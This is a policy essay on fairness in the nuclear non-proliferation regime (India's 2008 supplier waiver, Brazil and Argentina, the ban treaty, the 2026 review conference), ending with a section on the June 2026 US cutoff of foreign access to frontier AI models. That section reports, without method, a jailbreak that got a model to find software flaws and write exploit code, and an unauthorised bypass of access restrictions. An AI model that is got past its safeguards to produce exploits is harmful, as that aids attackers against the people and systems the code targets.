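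The export rules kept India from relieving its uranium shortage, though they had not caused it. The best evidence comes from the Lok Sabha's *Capacity of Atomic Plants* (2012). Nine reactors under safeguards were running at full power on imported fuel, while ten that used Indian uranium still could not. Four of the nine had depended on Indian uranium until 2010–11.

Indian leaders called the export rules a "technology denial regime". They objected that exporters refused to supply fuel and reactors even for plants India was willing to open to inspectors, so the civil programme suffered because of the military one. V. C. Trivedi had complained of "atomic apartheid" in 1967, when there were few such restrictions, but by the 1990s the phrase described India's position fairly well.

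The exporters reasonably replied that safeguards on individual plants cannot stop imported fuel from freeing Indian uranium for weapons. Even if inspectors account for every gram of fuel imported for a power station, India no longer needs its own uranium to run that station and can use it in weapons.

### The agreement with the United States

On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would seek full civil nuclear cooperation. Sengupta and Mazzetti (2008) reported in *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* that India was a possible counterweight to China and a large market for reactors. India agreed to separate its civil and military plants and open the civil ones to inspection.

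In March 2006, India's Ministry of External Affairs published the country's plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*. It said India was ready to assume "the same responsibilities and practices" as leading nuclear countries such as the United States, and to receive the same benefits. India was now asking for equality with the nuclear powers rather than with countries that had given up nuclear weapons.

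India offered to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014, which would raise the share of capacity under inspection from 19 to 65 per cent. The 22 included reactors under construction but not India's experimental breeders. Only eight of the 14 were new, since four were already under safeguards and two more were the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

India kept the other eight power reactors outside safeguards, along with its enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing plants and the research reactor Dhruva. It also excluded its breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. It promised to close CIRUS in 2010 but did not agree to inspections there. Future civil reactors would come under safeguards, but India alone would decide which ones were civil.

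The five nuclear-weapon states also choose which of their plants to open to inspectors. India accepted a stricter arrangement by agreeing to keep its civil plants under safeguards permanently. But the preamble to its agreement with the IAEA mentions unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies fail. Critics feared that India might use this to withdraw plants from inspection, though the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the agreement's termination clauses took precedence.

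The agreement nearly brought down Singh's government. His Communist allies withdrew their support in July 2008, but he survived a confidence vote on 22 July. The BJP, which had wanted recognition for India's arsenal in 1998, also opposed the agreement, arguing that it would restrict India's weapons programme.

### How the United States won the waiver

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 45 members by 2008, including China, which had joined in 2004. The United States proposed an exemption that would neither end trade if India tested again nor forbid sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted both restrictions. India insisted on a "clean" exemption.

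The decisive meeting began in Vienna on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated his country's pledges not to test nuclear weapons and not to use them first. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports that one European diplomat called the statement the turning point. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* notes that the statement contained no new commitment. The day before Mukherjee's statement, a spokesman for India's governing party had said that it was ready to test "a hundred times" if the national interest required it.

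American pressure probably mattered more. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, made at least two dozen phone calls in two days. A European diplomat told Varadarajan that his government and others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Each of the remaining objectors had the veto that Kissinger had promised the French, but none was willing to use it alone. An Indian official explained that they were a problem as long as they stayed together, but that none "wanted to be the last man standing".

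Accounts of China's role differ. Varadarajan's Indian source said that China raised no specific objection, asked for time to consult Beijing, and then agreed before Austria, Ireland and New Zealand did. The American analyst Lewis (2008) wrote that China had apparently tried to block the exemption behind the scenes until Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved the exemption on 6 September. A diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with "complete silence", according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. The exemption's text, *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets members supply Indian civil plants that are under safeguards. It is "based on" India's commitments, including its moratorium on tests, but no clause ends the trade if India breaks them. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption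 "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements, but these did not bind the other members. The group would need a consensus to cut India off, so a single supplier friendly to India could block the move.

### Arguments for and against the exemption

Supporters argued that India would keep its bomb whatever the exporters did, so it was better to have the country partly inside the system. Exclusion had failed to disarm it. The agreement brought inspectors into eight more power reactors, and India promised to follow the group's export rules. That promise was a real gain, because American officials had asked India in 1998 to stop undermining those rules.

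However, India had already done much of what it promised. Its separation plan listed its export controls and test moratorium among commitments it had "already" fulfilled. Of the four terms that Strobe Talbott put to Jaswant Singh in 1998, India fully met only the one on export rules.

Weiss thinks the agreement did not compromise India's weapons programme "in the least", because India could now save all its own uranium for bombs. He quotes a *Times of India* editorial that praised the deal and said somebody had finally let India "have its cake and eat it too". Canada, whose reactor had provided the plutonium for the 1974 explosion, sold India about 250 tonnes of uranium in 2015–16, according to figures given to the Lok Sabha.

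The strongest objection to the exemption is that it was unfair to countries that had renounced nuclear weapons. They had opened their whole nuclear industry to inspectors and could buy reactors and fuel in return. India could now buy most of the same things while keeping its weapons and barring inspectors from a third of its power capacity. A government that had given up the bomb partly for trade could reasonably feel cheated.

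The disarmament group WILPF also said that the waiver violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is doubtful, because Article III requires safeguards on exported nuclear items, not on everything the buyer owns. The waiver did contradict a political promise that the treaty's members made in 1995, when they endorsed the stricter rule at the conference that made the treaty permanent. One diplomat in Vienna asked, "NPT RIP?", but no member has since left the treaty to follow India's example. The damage to the treaty's legitimacy is harder to measure. Weiss argues that each concession to a country outside the treaty makes it harder to reject the claim by Iran, a member, that it has a right to enrich uranium.

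### Pakistan's counter-charge and the membership dispute

Pakistan now made the charge of discrimination that India had made for forty years. In July 2008 it voiced strong reservations at the IAEA about India's safeguards agreement, but the agency's board approved it by consensus. Pakistan called the exemption discriminatory and asked for the same access to nuclear trade. It also cited the exemption when it blocked talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, arguing that India could now build up its stocks faster.

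American officials answered that Pakistan's record was different. The head of its enrichment programme, A. Q. Khan, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This was a good reason to refuse Pakistan, but the group had not made a clean export record a test for all countries outside the treaty. The exemption named only India, so the 1992 rule still applied to Pakistan and Israel.

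China agreed to build two more power reactors for Pakistan at Chashma, arguing that they fell under an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The United States disputed this, but it had just persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule that would have barred the sale.

India then sought to join the group. The United States announced its support in 2010, and members discussed India's membership in 2011 and 2012 without reaching a decision. India formally applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that new members must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the group should first agree on a common approach to all applicants outside the treaty. Indian officials pointed out that France had belonged to the group for years before it joined the treaty. China replied that France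 was a founder and had never had to apply.

India wanted members to judge it on its own record, while China wanted one rule for India and Pakistan, which on its face was the fairer procedure. But China was selling reactors to Pakistan, which met neither the treaty condition nor the 1992 rule. This suggests that China cared more about its ally Pakistan and its rival India than about a treaty it had once denounced.

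The group came closest to a general rule for admitting states outside the treaty in December 2016, when its former chairman, Rafael Grossi, circulated a draft list of nine commitments for applicants. Critics thought the list so loose that India could claim to meet it already, and the members did not adopt it. Between June 2016 and January 2018, India joined the three other main export control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials. China could not block India's entry because it belongs to none of these groups.

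India's complaint therefore led to an exception for India but did not make the rules fairer, and in some respects they became less equal. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made treaty membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, which shut India out of that trade again. Some Indians had already denounced a similar decision by the G-8 industrial powers as a breach of the spirit of the American agreement. But India had promised, as part of the bargain, not to transfer such technology "to states that do not have them", so it was helping to enforce a division between haves and have-nots while objecting to its own place in it.

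India accepted inspectors in eight more reactors in exchange for fuel and trade, which suggests that its complaint about civil technology was a genuine bargaining demand. It was less willing to negotiate over its complaint about the weapons treaties. In March 2009, six months after the waiver, Indian officials repeated that India would not sign a test ban unless it led to disarmament within a credible time.

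Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group would add little to what India can buy, but it would give India a vote on future rules and a veto over Pakistan's admission. In June 2026, ten years after applying, India was still not a member of the 48-member group and was still collecting endorsements. The latest came from Slovakia, which promised a "constructive approach", according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

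## States that shared the complaint and did not build weapons

Brazil and Argentina had more reason than most to resent India's exemption. Both abstained alongside India when the General Assembly voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968. They stayed out of the treaty for more than 25 years and secretly learned to enrich uranium, but neither built a bomb. By 1998 both had joined the treaty, though its text had not changed, and had given up the freedom to build nuclear weapons that India kept.

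### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil's objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 resembled India's. Brazil saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty, and American records at the National Security Archive show that it also wanted to be able to make peaceful nuclear explosives, which the treaty forbade. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, Brazil's ambassador to the United Nations and later to Washington, made the broadest form of the complaint in 1971, when he accused the great powers of trying to freeze the distribution of world power. In his view, they had done this first in the United Nations Charter, which gave the victors of 1945 permanent seats on the Security Council, and then in the treaty, which treated strong countries as adult and responsible and weak ones as neither.

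Araújo Castro was right that the UN Charter and the Non-Proliferation Treaty each turned the balance of power of its time into lasting legal privileges. But the treaty froze only nuclear status, which is one kind of power. West Germany and Japan both joined it and became far more influential than they had been in 1968.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and gave all its Latin American members the same duties, yet neither Brazil nor Argentina let it bind them. Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify. Brazil ratified in 1968 but refused to waive a condition that kept the treaty from taking effect for Brazil until every eligible country had joined. Both insisted that the treaty allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. If their main objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been its two classes of members, they should have found Tlatelolco much easier to accept.

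Argentina was also watching Brazil. American officials worried about a "chain reaction" in which Argentina and Chile would stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Brazil did, and Pakistan would stay out because India did.

Argentina's military government began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in 1978 and announced it in November 1983, weeks before handing power to civilians. Brazil's armed forces started a "parallel programme" in 1979, outside the safeguards that covered the technology bought from West Germany. The navy developed centrifuges, officially to make fuel for submarines, and the government announced its success in 1987. The air force dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that seems to have been meant for a nuclear test. President Fernando Collor closed it in September 1990, throwing in a shovelful of lime for the cameras. There is no good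 evidence that either government decided to build a weapon, but both kept the option open, as India did in 1968.

Argentina and Brazil had begun to settle their differences while generals still ruled both countries. They ended a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Each told the other about its enrichment work shortly before announcing it publicly. After civilians took over, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney toured each other's once-secret plants in 1987 and 1988.

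On 18 July 1991, in Guadalajara, Argentina and Brazil signed a treaty that renounced all nuclear explosives and created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. An agreement that December let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect alongside them. The Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect for both countries in 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998.

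The treaty's inequality cannot explain this change, because the treaty remained just as unequal. Brazil and Argentina had last fought each other in 1852, so their rivalry was not very dangerous, and mutual inspection removed much of the remaining suspicion. The new civilian presidents also wanted control over their armed forces, including the secret programmes. Both countries were deep in debt and needed foreign investment and technology. In 1990 West Germany, a major supplier to both, announced that it would require its customers to open their whole nuclear industry to inspectors, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

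Etel Solingen's argument about leaders' political survival fits the last of these steps well, because Collor and Argentina's Carlos Menem were opening their economies and needed foreign goodwill. It fits the beginning less well, because the generals who signed the 1980 agreement were hardly the same kind of economic reformers in both countries.

Fairness may have mattered more to the form of the settlement than to the decision itself. Each government accepted from its neighbour, on equal terms, the kind of inspection it had refused under a treaty that exempted the five nuclear-weapon states. Like France and China, they had already accepted most of the treaty's duties by the time they joined, but they joined without the privileges of nuclear-weapon states.

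Brazil also maintained the complaint after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its Congress approved membership on the understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would carry out Article VI. In its 2008 defence strategy, the government said it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until those states had made progress on disarmament. It was referring mainly to the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. This is better evidence that the complaint affects conduct than anything Brazil said in 1968. But Brazil also wanted to protect its centrifuge designs and build a nuclear-powered submarine, so it had practical reasons to resist wider inspections.

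### American allies and Sweden

Italy, West Germany and Australia had the industry to attempt a bomb, and all disliked the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy resented its second-class status, but Australia worried more about its safety. Australia's Atomic Energy Commission was confident it could build a weapon "on short notice", and the prime minister did not want to give up the option for as long as 25 years without knowing how the region would develop. West Germany was still undecided months after the negotiations ended, although President Johnson joked that the Germans had "practically written the Treaty". All three countries signed in 1969 or 1970 and had ratified by 1975.

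They had American protection. India had sought protection from both superpowers and failed to get it, which suggests that a guarantee mattered more than the grievance. Sweden complicates the comparison. It was neutral, lay close to the nuclear-armed Soviet Union, had the means to build a bomb and had been studying one since the 1940s. It could reasonably expect Western help in a war, but nobody had promised any. It still gave up the work and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

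### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

Most critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty joined it and protested as members. By the 2010s many had concluded that the nuclear-weapon states would never agree to disarm on a schedule, and decided to write a ban without them. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start talks. The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 with 122 votes in favour, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026) by the Japanese disarmament campaigner Kawasaki. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

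The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has no cut-off date and gives no group of states special rights. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints its first article, in which each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, or to transfer or receive them. On paper, this fully answers the complaint about unequal rights. The treaty is weaker on inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, it does not specify which authority would verify that a nuclear-armed member had disarmed, and lets the members name one later.

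The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. When its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, it had 75 members and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Together, these make up just over half the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the countries under American nuclear protection. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the protected countries as the NATO members, South Korea, Australia and Japan.

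The nuclear powers had rejected the idea of a treaty banning nuclear weapons before anyone drafted one. *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (Egeland 2021) collects their statements at the United Nations. France called the campaign an "ideological approach that seeks to stigmatize and not to seek solutions", Russia called it a dangerous illusion, and the United States and China both called for pragmatism. On the day of the vote in 2017, the United States, Britain and France announced that they never intended to join, arguing that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. In 1998 Jaswant Singh had made the same argument to these governments, that deterrence works in the West.

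NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes that opponents also say the ban divides governments and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So far there is little sign that it has undermined that treaty. Members of the ban treaty have accepted a stricter version of the promise they had already made, and none has used it as a reason to leave the older treaty. Egeland responds to the charge of division by arguing that the pragmatic alternative has a poor record. After more than fifty years, governments have not completed any of the main steps they usually propose, such as bringing a test ban into force or ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. He grants that the number of warheads has fallen substantially since its peak in 1986.

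India and China had both demanded a rule that bound everyone equally, but both stayed away when other governments negotiated the ban. They may still have been sincere, since both had wanted all the nuclear powers to disarm and the ban cannot make any of them do so. But their absence shows that equal terms are not enough to win over a government that has the bomb and feels threatened.

Most of the countries in the treaty had little prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. South Africa, a former nuclear power, is an important exception, and its ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, presided over the 2026 review conference. The conference ended on 4 December with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The members agreed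 to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

The treaty has not visibly restrained the nuclear powers. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) found that the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, to more than 9,700.

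### The 2026 review conference

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had met in New York that spring, from 27 April to 22 May. Many non-nuclear-weapon states wanted firmer commitments on disarmament, and the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove them from successive drafts, the Arms Control Association reported. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker:

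- criticism of the modernization and expansion of arsenals
- a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first
- a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, which had expired in February
- a halt in the production of nuclear material for weapons
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply possessing the weapons indefinitely.

The last of these was close to what Jayantha Dhanapala had said when the members made the treaty permanent in 1995. The draft no longer committed the five to resume arms control negotiations urgently and called for "constructive dialogue" instead. But supporters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty defeated an American attempt to delete the passages supporting it.

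Even the weakened draft failed. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw there was no consensus and never put the text forward. The United States then proposed saving the section on improving reviews of the treaty. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

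Afterwards Ireland protested on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition, which includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The group had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States", given how much the others had shown. None of its members threatened to leave. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, said more bluntly that it was simply wrong for the nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation promises if they did not keep their own disarmament promises.

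### Disarmament and restraint

Nakamitsu's warning is a prediction about how governments behave, and its record so far is poor. Egeland recalls that a range of experts in the 1970s expected many more countries to build the bomb, or the treaty to fall apart, if the major powers did not disarm. Neither happened. According to Scheinman (2021), supporters of arms control are still generally confident that disarmament encourages restraint, while others are much less sure.

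In a 2012 article, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the arguments for and against a link between nuclear disarmament and nonproliferation. He assessed which of the ways disarmament might influence other governments were plausible, but did not run a statistical test. Cuts might show good faith, reduce the prestige of the weapons, or make other countries more willing to help enforce the rules. They might also frighten allies who depend on American protection into seeking their own bombs. Knopf concluded that a positive link probably exists but is usually modest, and that other causes matter more.

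Scott Sagan's three models of why states build nuclear weapons, published in 1996, help explain why the link between the complaint and building weapons would be modest. In the security model, a government builds because an enemy threatens it. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians push for the bomb because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, governments want or reject the bomb because of what it symbolizes about their country. Resentment of an unequal treaty belongs mostly in the norms model, though politicians can also exploit it at home, as the BJP did. Sagan argued that different models explain different cases. India's 1998 tests best fit the domestic politics model, though the other two also help explain them. Argentina and Brazil fit the domestic politics model too, but there domestic politics worked against the weapons option.

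Nina Tannenwald, writing in 2013 about justice and fairness in the treaty system, gave more weight to the complaint, arguing that governments that think the rules are unfair are less willing to strengthen them. Brazil's refusal of wider inspections is the kind of behaviour she had in mind. A study that counts only bombs would leave out this refusal and list Brazil simply as a country that complied.

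### What the statistics can identify

Researchers have also compared many countries over many years to see whether joining the treaty makes a government less likely to seek the bomb. This is hard to determine because governments with no interest in nuclear weapons are the most willing to sign, so members would show more restraint than holdouts even if the treaty had no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how inclined each government was to make treaty commitments from its record of joining many other treaties, and compared governments with similar inclinations. They found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives their two explanations: inspections and meetings reduce uncertainty about what other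 countries are doing and make cheating riskier, and the treaty strengthens opponents of the bomb in domestic politics.

The correction is clever but cannot be complete, because a government may favor treaties in general and still have a particular reason to want, or not to want, nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 quantitative studies with varied results and questions whether the effect can be identified at all. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has left the treaty to do so. The treaty has 191 members, which leaves almost no holdouts for comparison.

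Kaplow (2014) explains compliance without relying on fairness. He argues that where governments restrain themselves because they expect others to do the same, a treaty's record of past compliance should influence future compliance. He found strong support for this in data on violations of the non-proliferation rules. If he is right, cheating by one member may damage compliance more than the treaty's unequal terms, which have been known since 1968.

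These studies record whether a government joined the treaty, whether it sought weapons and sometimes whether it broke a rule. They do not measure legitimacy directly, so a government that thinks the rule rightful looks the same in the data as one that fears sanctions. Dozens of countries have complained about unequal rights for decades, so the complaint cannot by itself explain why a handful of them built the bomb. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to compare governments that had similar enemies, protectors and technical means but differed in how fair they thought the treaty was. Ten nuclear powers are too few for that comparison. The statistics can therefore count against the claim that resentment is enough to produce a bomb, but they cannot show that resentment has no effect.

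### The treaty as great-power collusion

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could only have worked as both a grand bargain that most countries wanted and a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Scholars have tended to describe it as one or the other. In Coe and Vaynman's game-theoretic model, most governments prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will do without the bomb if others do. A few want it regardless, and somebody has to stop them, because if they succeed, the others lose their reason to hold back.

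Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries could build the bomb and two of them want it whatever the others do. Each superpower would lose 6 points if the bomb spread widely, and stopping one determined country would use up 4 points. Stopping both would use up 8, so neither superpower would do it alone. If they split the work, each would lose 4 points instead of 6, and both would be better off. But coercing all ten countries would use up 20 points each, so they would not try. Policing is therefore worthwhile for the superpowers only because most countries comply willingly, and those countries comply because they expect the superpowers to stop the determined few.

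The superpowers also have to act together, because if Washington held back its allies while Moscow armed its own, Washington would lose by its restraint. Coe and Vaynman think the two became willing to cooperate after seeing how difficult France and China were as nuclear-armed allies. They document the cooperation in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and find support for their model in data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that failed to join or comply. They conclude that the system has substantially reduced proliferation, but they infer this from the model, so it depends on the model being right.

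In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubted that trouble with France and China caused the change. He thought Moscow cared mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilize Europe once each could destroy the other. Hunt raises a different objection in his doctoral dissertation, *Into the bargain*. He argues that Soviet-American cooperation was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient, and that countries without the bomb wrote some of their own preferences into it. The non-aligned members' role in Article VI supports him. This is consistent with the model, since the superpowers needed willing members and so had a reason to make concessions.

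The model shows that the monopoly charge can be true of a treaty that most countries are right to want. The superpowers colluded to protect their position, and most other governments gained from it. In the model, most states comply willingly because it is in their interest, and the rest comply out of fear, so whether the rule is rightful plays no part in their decisions.

Resentment could still matter if it turned willing members into unwilling ones. In the invented example, a third determined country would raise each superpower's enforcement burden to 6, equal to the benefit it gets from enforcement. With a fourth, the superpowers would do better to stop enforcing the rule. A small change in attitudes could therefore have a large effect, although neither the model nor the history of Brazil and Argentina is evidence that resentment alone would produce that change.

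Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asked what would happen when there were no longer two superpowers willing to share the burden, and whether China would cooperate as the Soviet Union had. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that competition among the United States, China and Russia was eroding the cooperation the system had depended on. At the review conference four months later, the five nuclear-weapon states could still cooperate to delete commitments about their own arsenals, but not to address Iran, the member whose compliance was most in doubt.

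## The 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American AI models

For eighteen days in June 2026, an American order barred every foreigner from two of the world's most capable AI models. Only a few companies build such models, which specialists call frontier AI, and most governments rely on American companies for them. The order put those governments in a position India had experienced in nuclear trade, although no treaty divides countries into those that may have advanced AI and those that may not.

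### A restricted release

On 7 April 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Attackers could use that skill as easily as defenders, so Anthropic did not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access to repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. *Project Glasswing*, a company document named after the programme, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

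The danger from Mythos was real. According to *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan, 2026), published by the defence institute IDSA, the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The scan cost less than $50 in computing. Defenders usually have some time to repair a newly found flaw before anyone works out how to exploit it, but Mythos could find a flaw and work out how to exploit it almost at once.

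Nearly all the chosen organisations were American. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, names Britain's AI Security Institute as the one exception. Pradhan considered the restriction defensible but objected that a private company was deciding which other private companies got access, with no statute, treaty or means of holding it to account. On the day of the announcement, a small group bypassed the restriction and got into Mythos through a contractor.

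Access also depended on the American government, which reportedly stopped Anthropic from adding partners that spring. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, attributes this to worries about security and proliferation. Pradhan suggests a possible reason that is more practical, that officials feared more users would leave too little computing power for the government's own work.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water or health care. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement named no countries, but Free Press Journal listed India among the countries included. It is doubtful that Indian organisations made much use of the model in the ten days before the cut-off.

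### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released a newer model on 9 June in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for the programme's partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

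The department's letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to be a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

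In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere, at least as far as the reported jailbreak was concerned. The government may have been more concerned about future jailbreaks, since Anthropic itself doubts that any company can prevent them all.

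The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

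That same day Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this limit and argues that such a process should not become the long-term default. The request would have been hard to refuse two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and it promised officials earlier access to future models. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad because Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government. This is probably why *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported in early July that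 Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5. India was still asking for access after the legal ban ended. The government later lifted the limits on OpenAI too, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis published in October.

### The chip tiers of 2025

Washington had tried a more orderly way of sorting countries eighteen months earlier. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued a rule that divided every country into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries fell in between, including India, Switzerland and NATO member Poland. Each had a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, though approved companies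 and cooperative governments could get more.

The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run a copy needs them. A bank in Mumbai could still have used such a model over the internet under the rule, which the June 2026 order prevented.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule burdened American companies and would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Italian officials had similarly complained of "second-class status" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this time the complaint came from the government that wrote the rule.

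The 2026 order had no tiers, so it treated a French hospital and a Chinese spy agency alike. In that sense it treated foreigners more equally than the chip rule did, but allies liked it less. With a published list, a government at least knows which tier it is in and what it might do to move up.

### Access, rules and national models

India's first demand was for access. In April, Indian payment companies including Razorpay and Pine Labs asked Anthropic to let them test their own systems with Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of India's banks, and her ministry called the threat "unprecedented". Business Today's *We need something far more versatile…* (2026) reported that she told them not much was known about Mythos and few people had tested it.

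Within a week, Indian officials were in talks with the American government and Anthropic. They wanted "equitable" access, meaning that Indian companies should be able to protect the country's critical systems (Kumar, 2026, *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*). They were not asking for every country to have the model.

The request had a practical basis. Customers everywhere, including in India, benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw that Mythos has found, but American partners had little reason to examine software that Indian companies had written for Indian banks and ministries. In May Infosys was looking for ways to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

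After 12 June India also wanted reliable access. S. Krishnan, the senior official in its information technology ministry, raised the matter in Washington and said that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in a technology people were expected to use. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, promised only a "gradual measured approach" for India and other trusted partners. The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout* reported both remarks.

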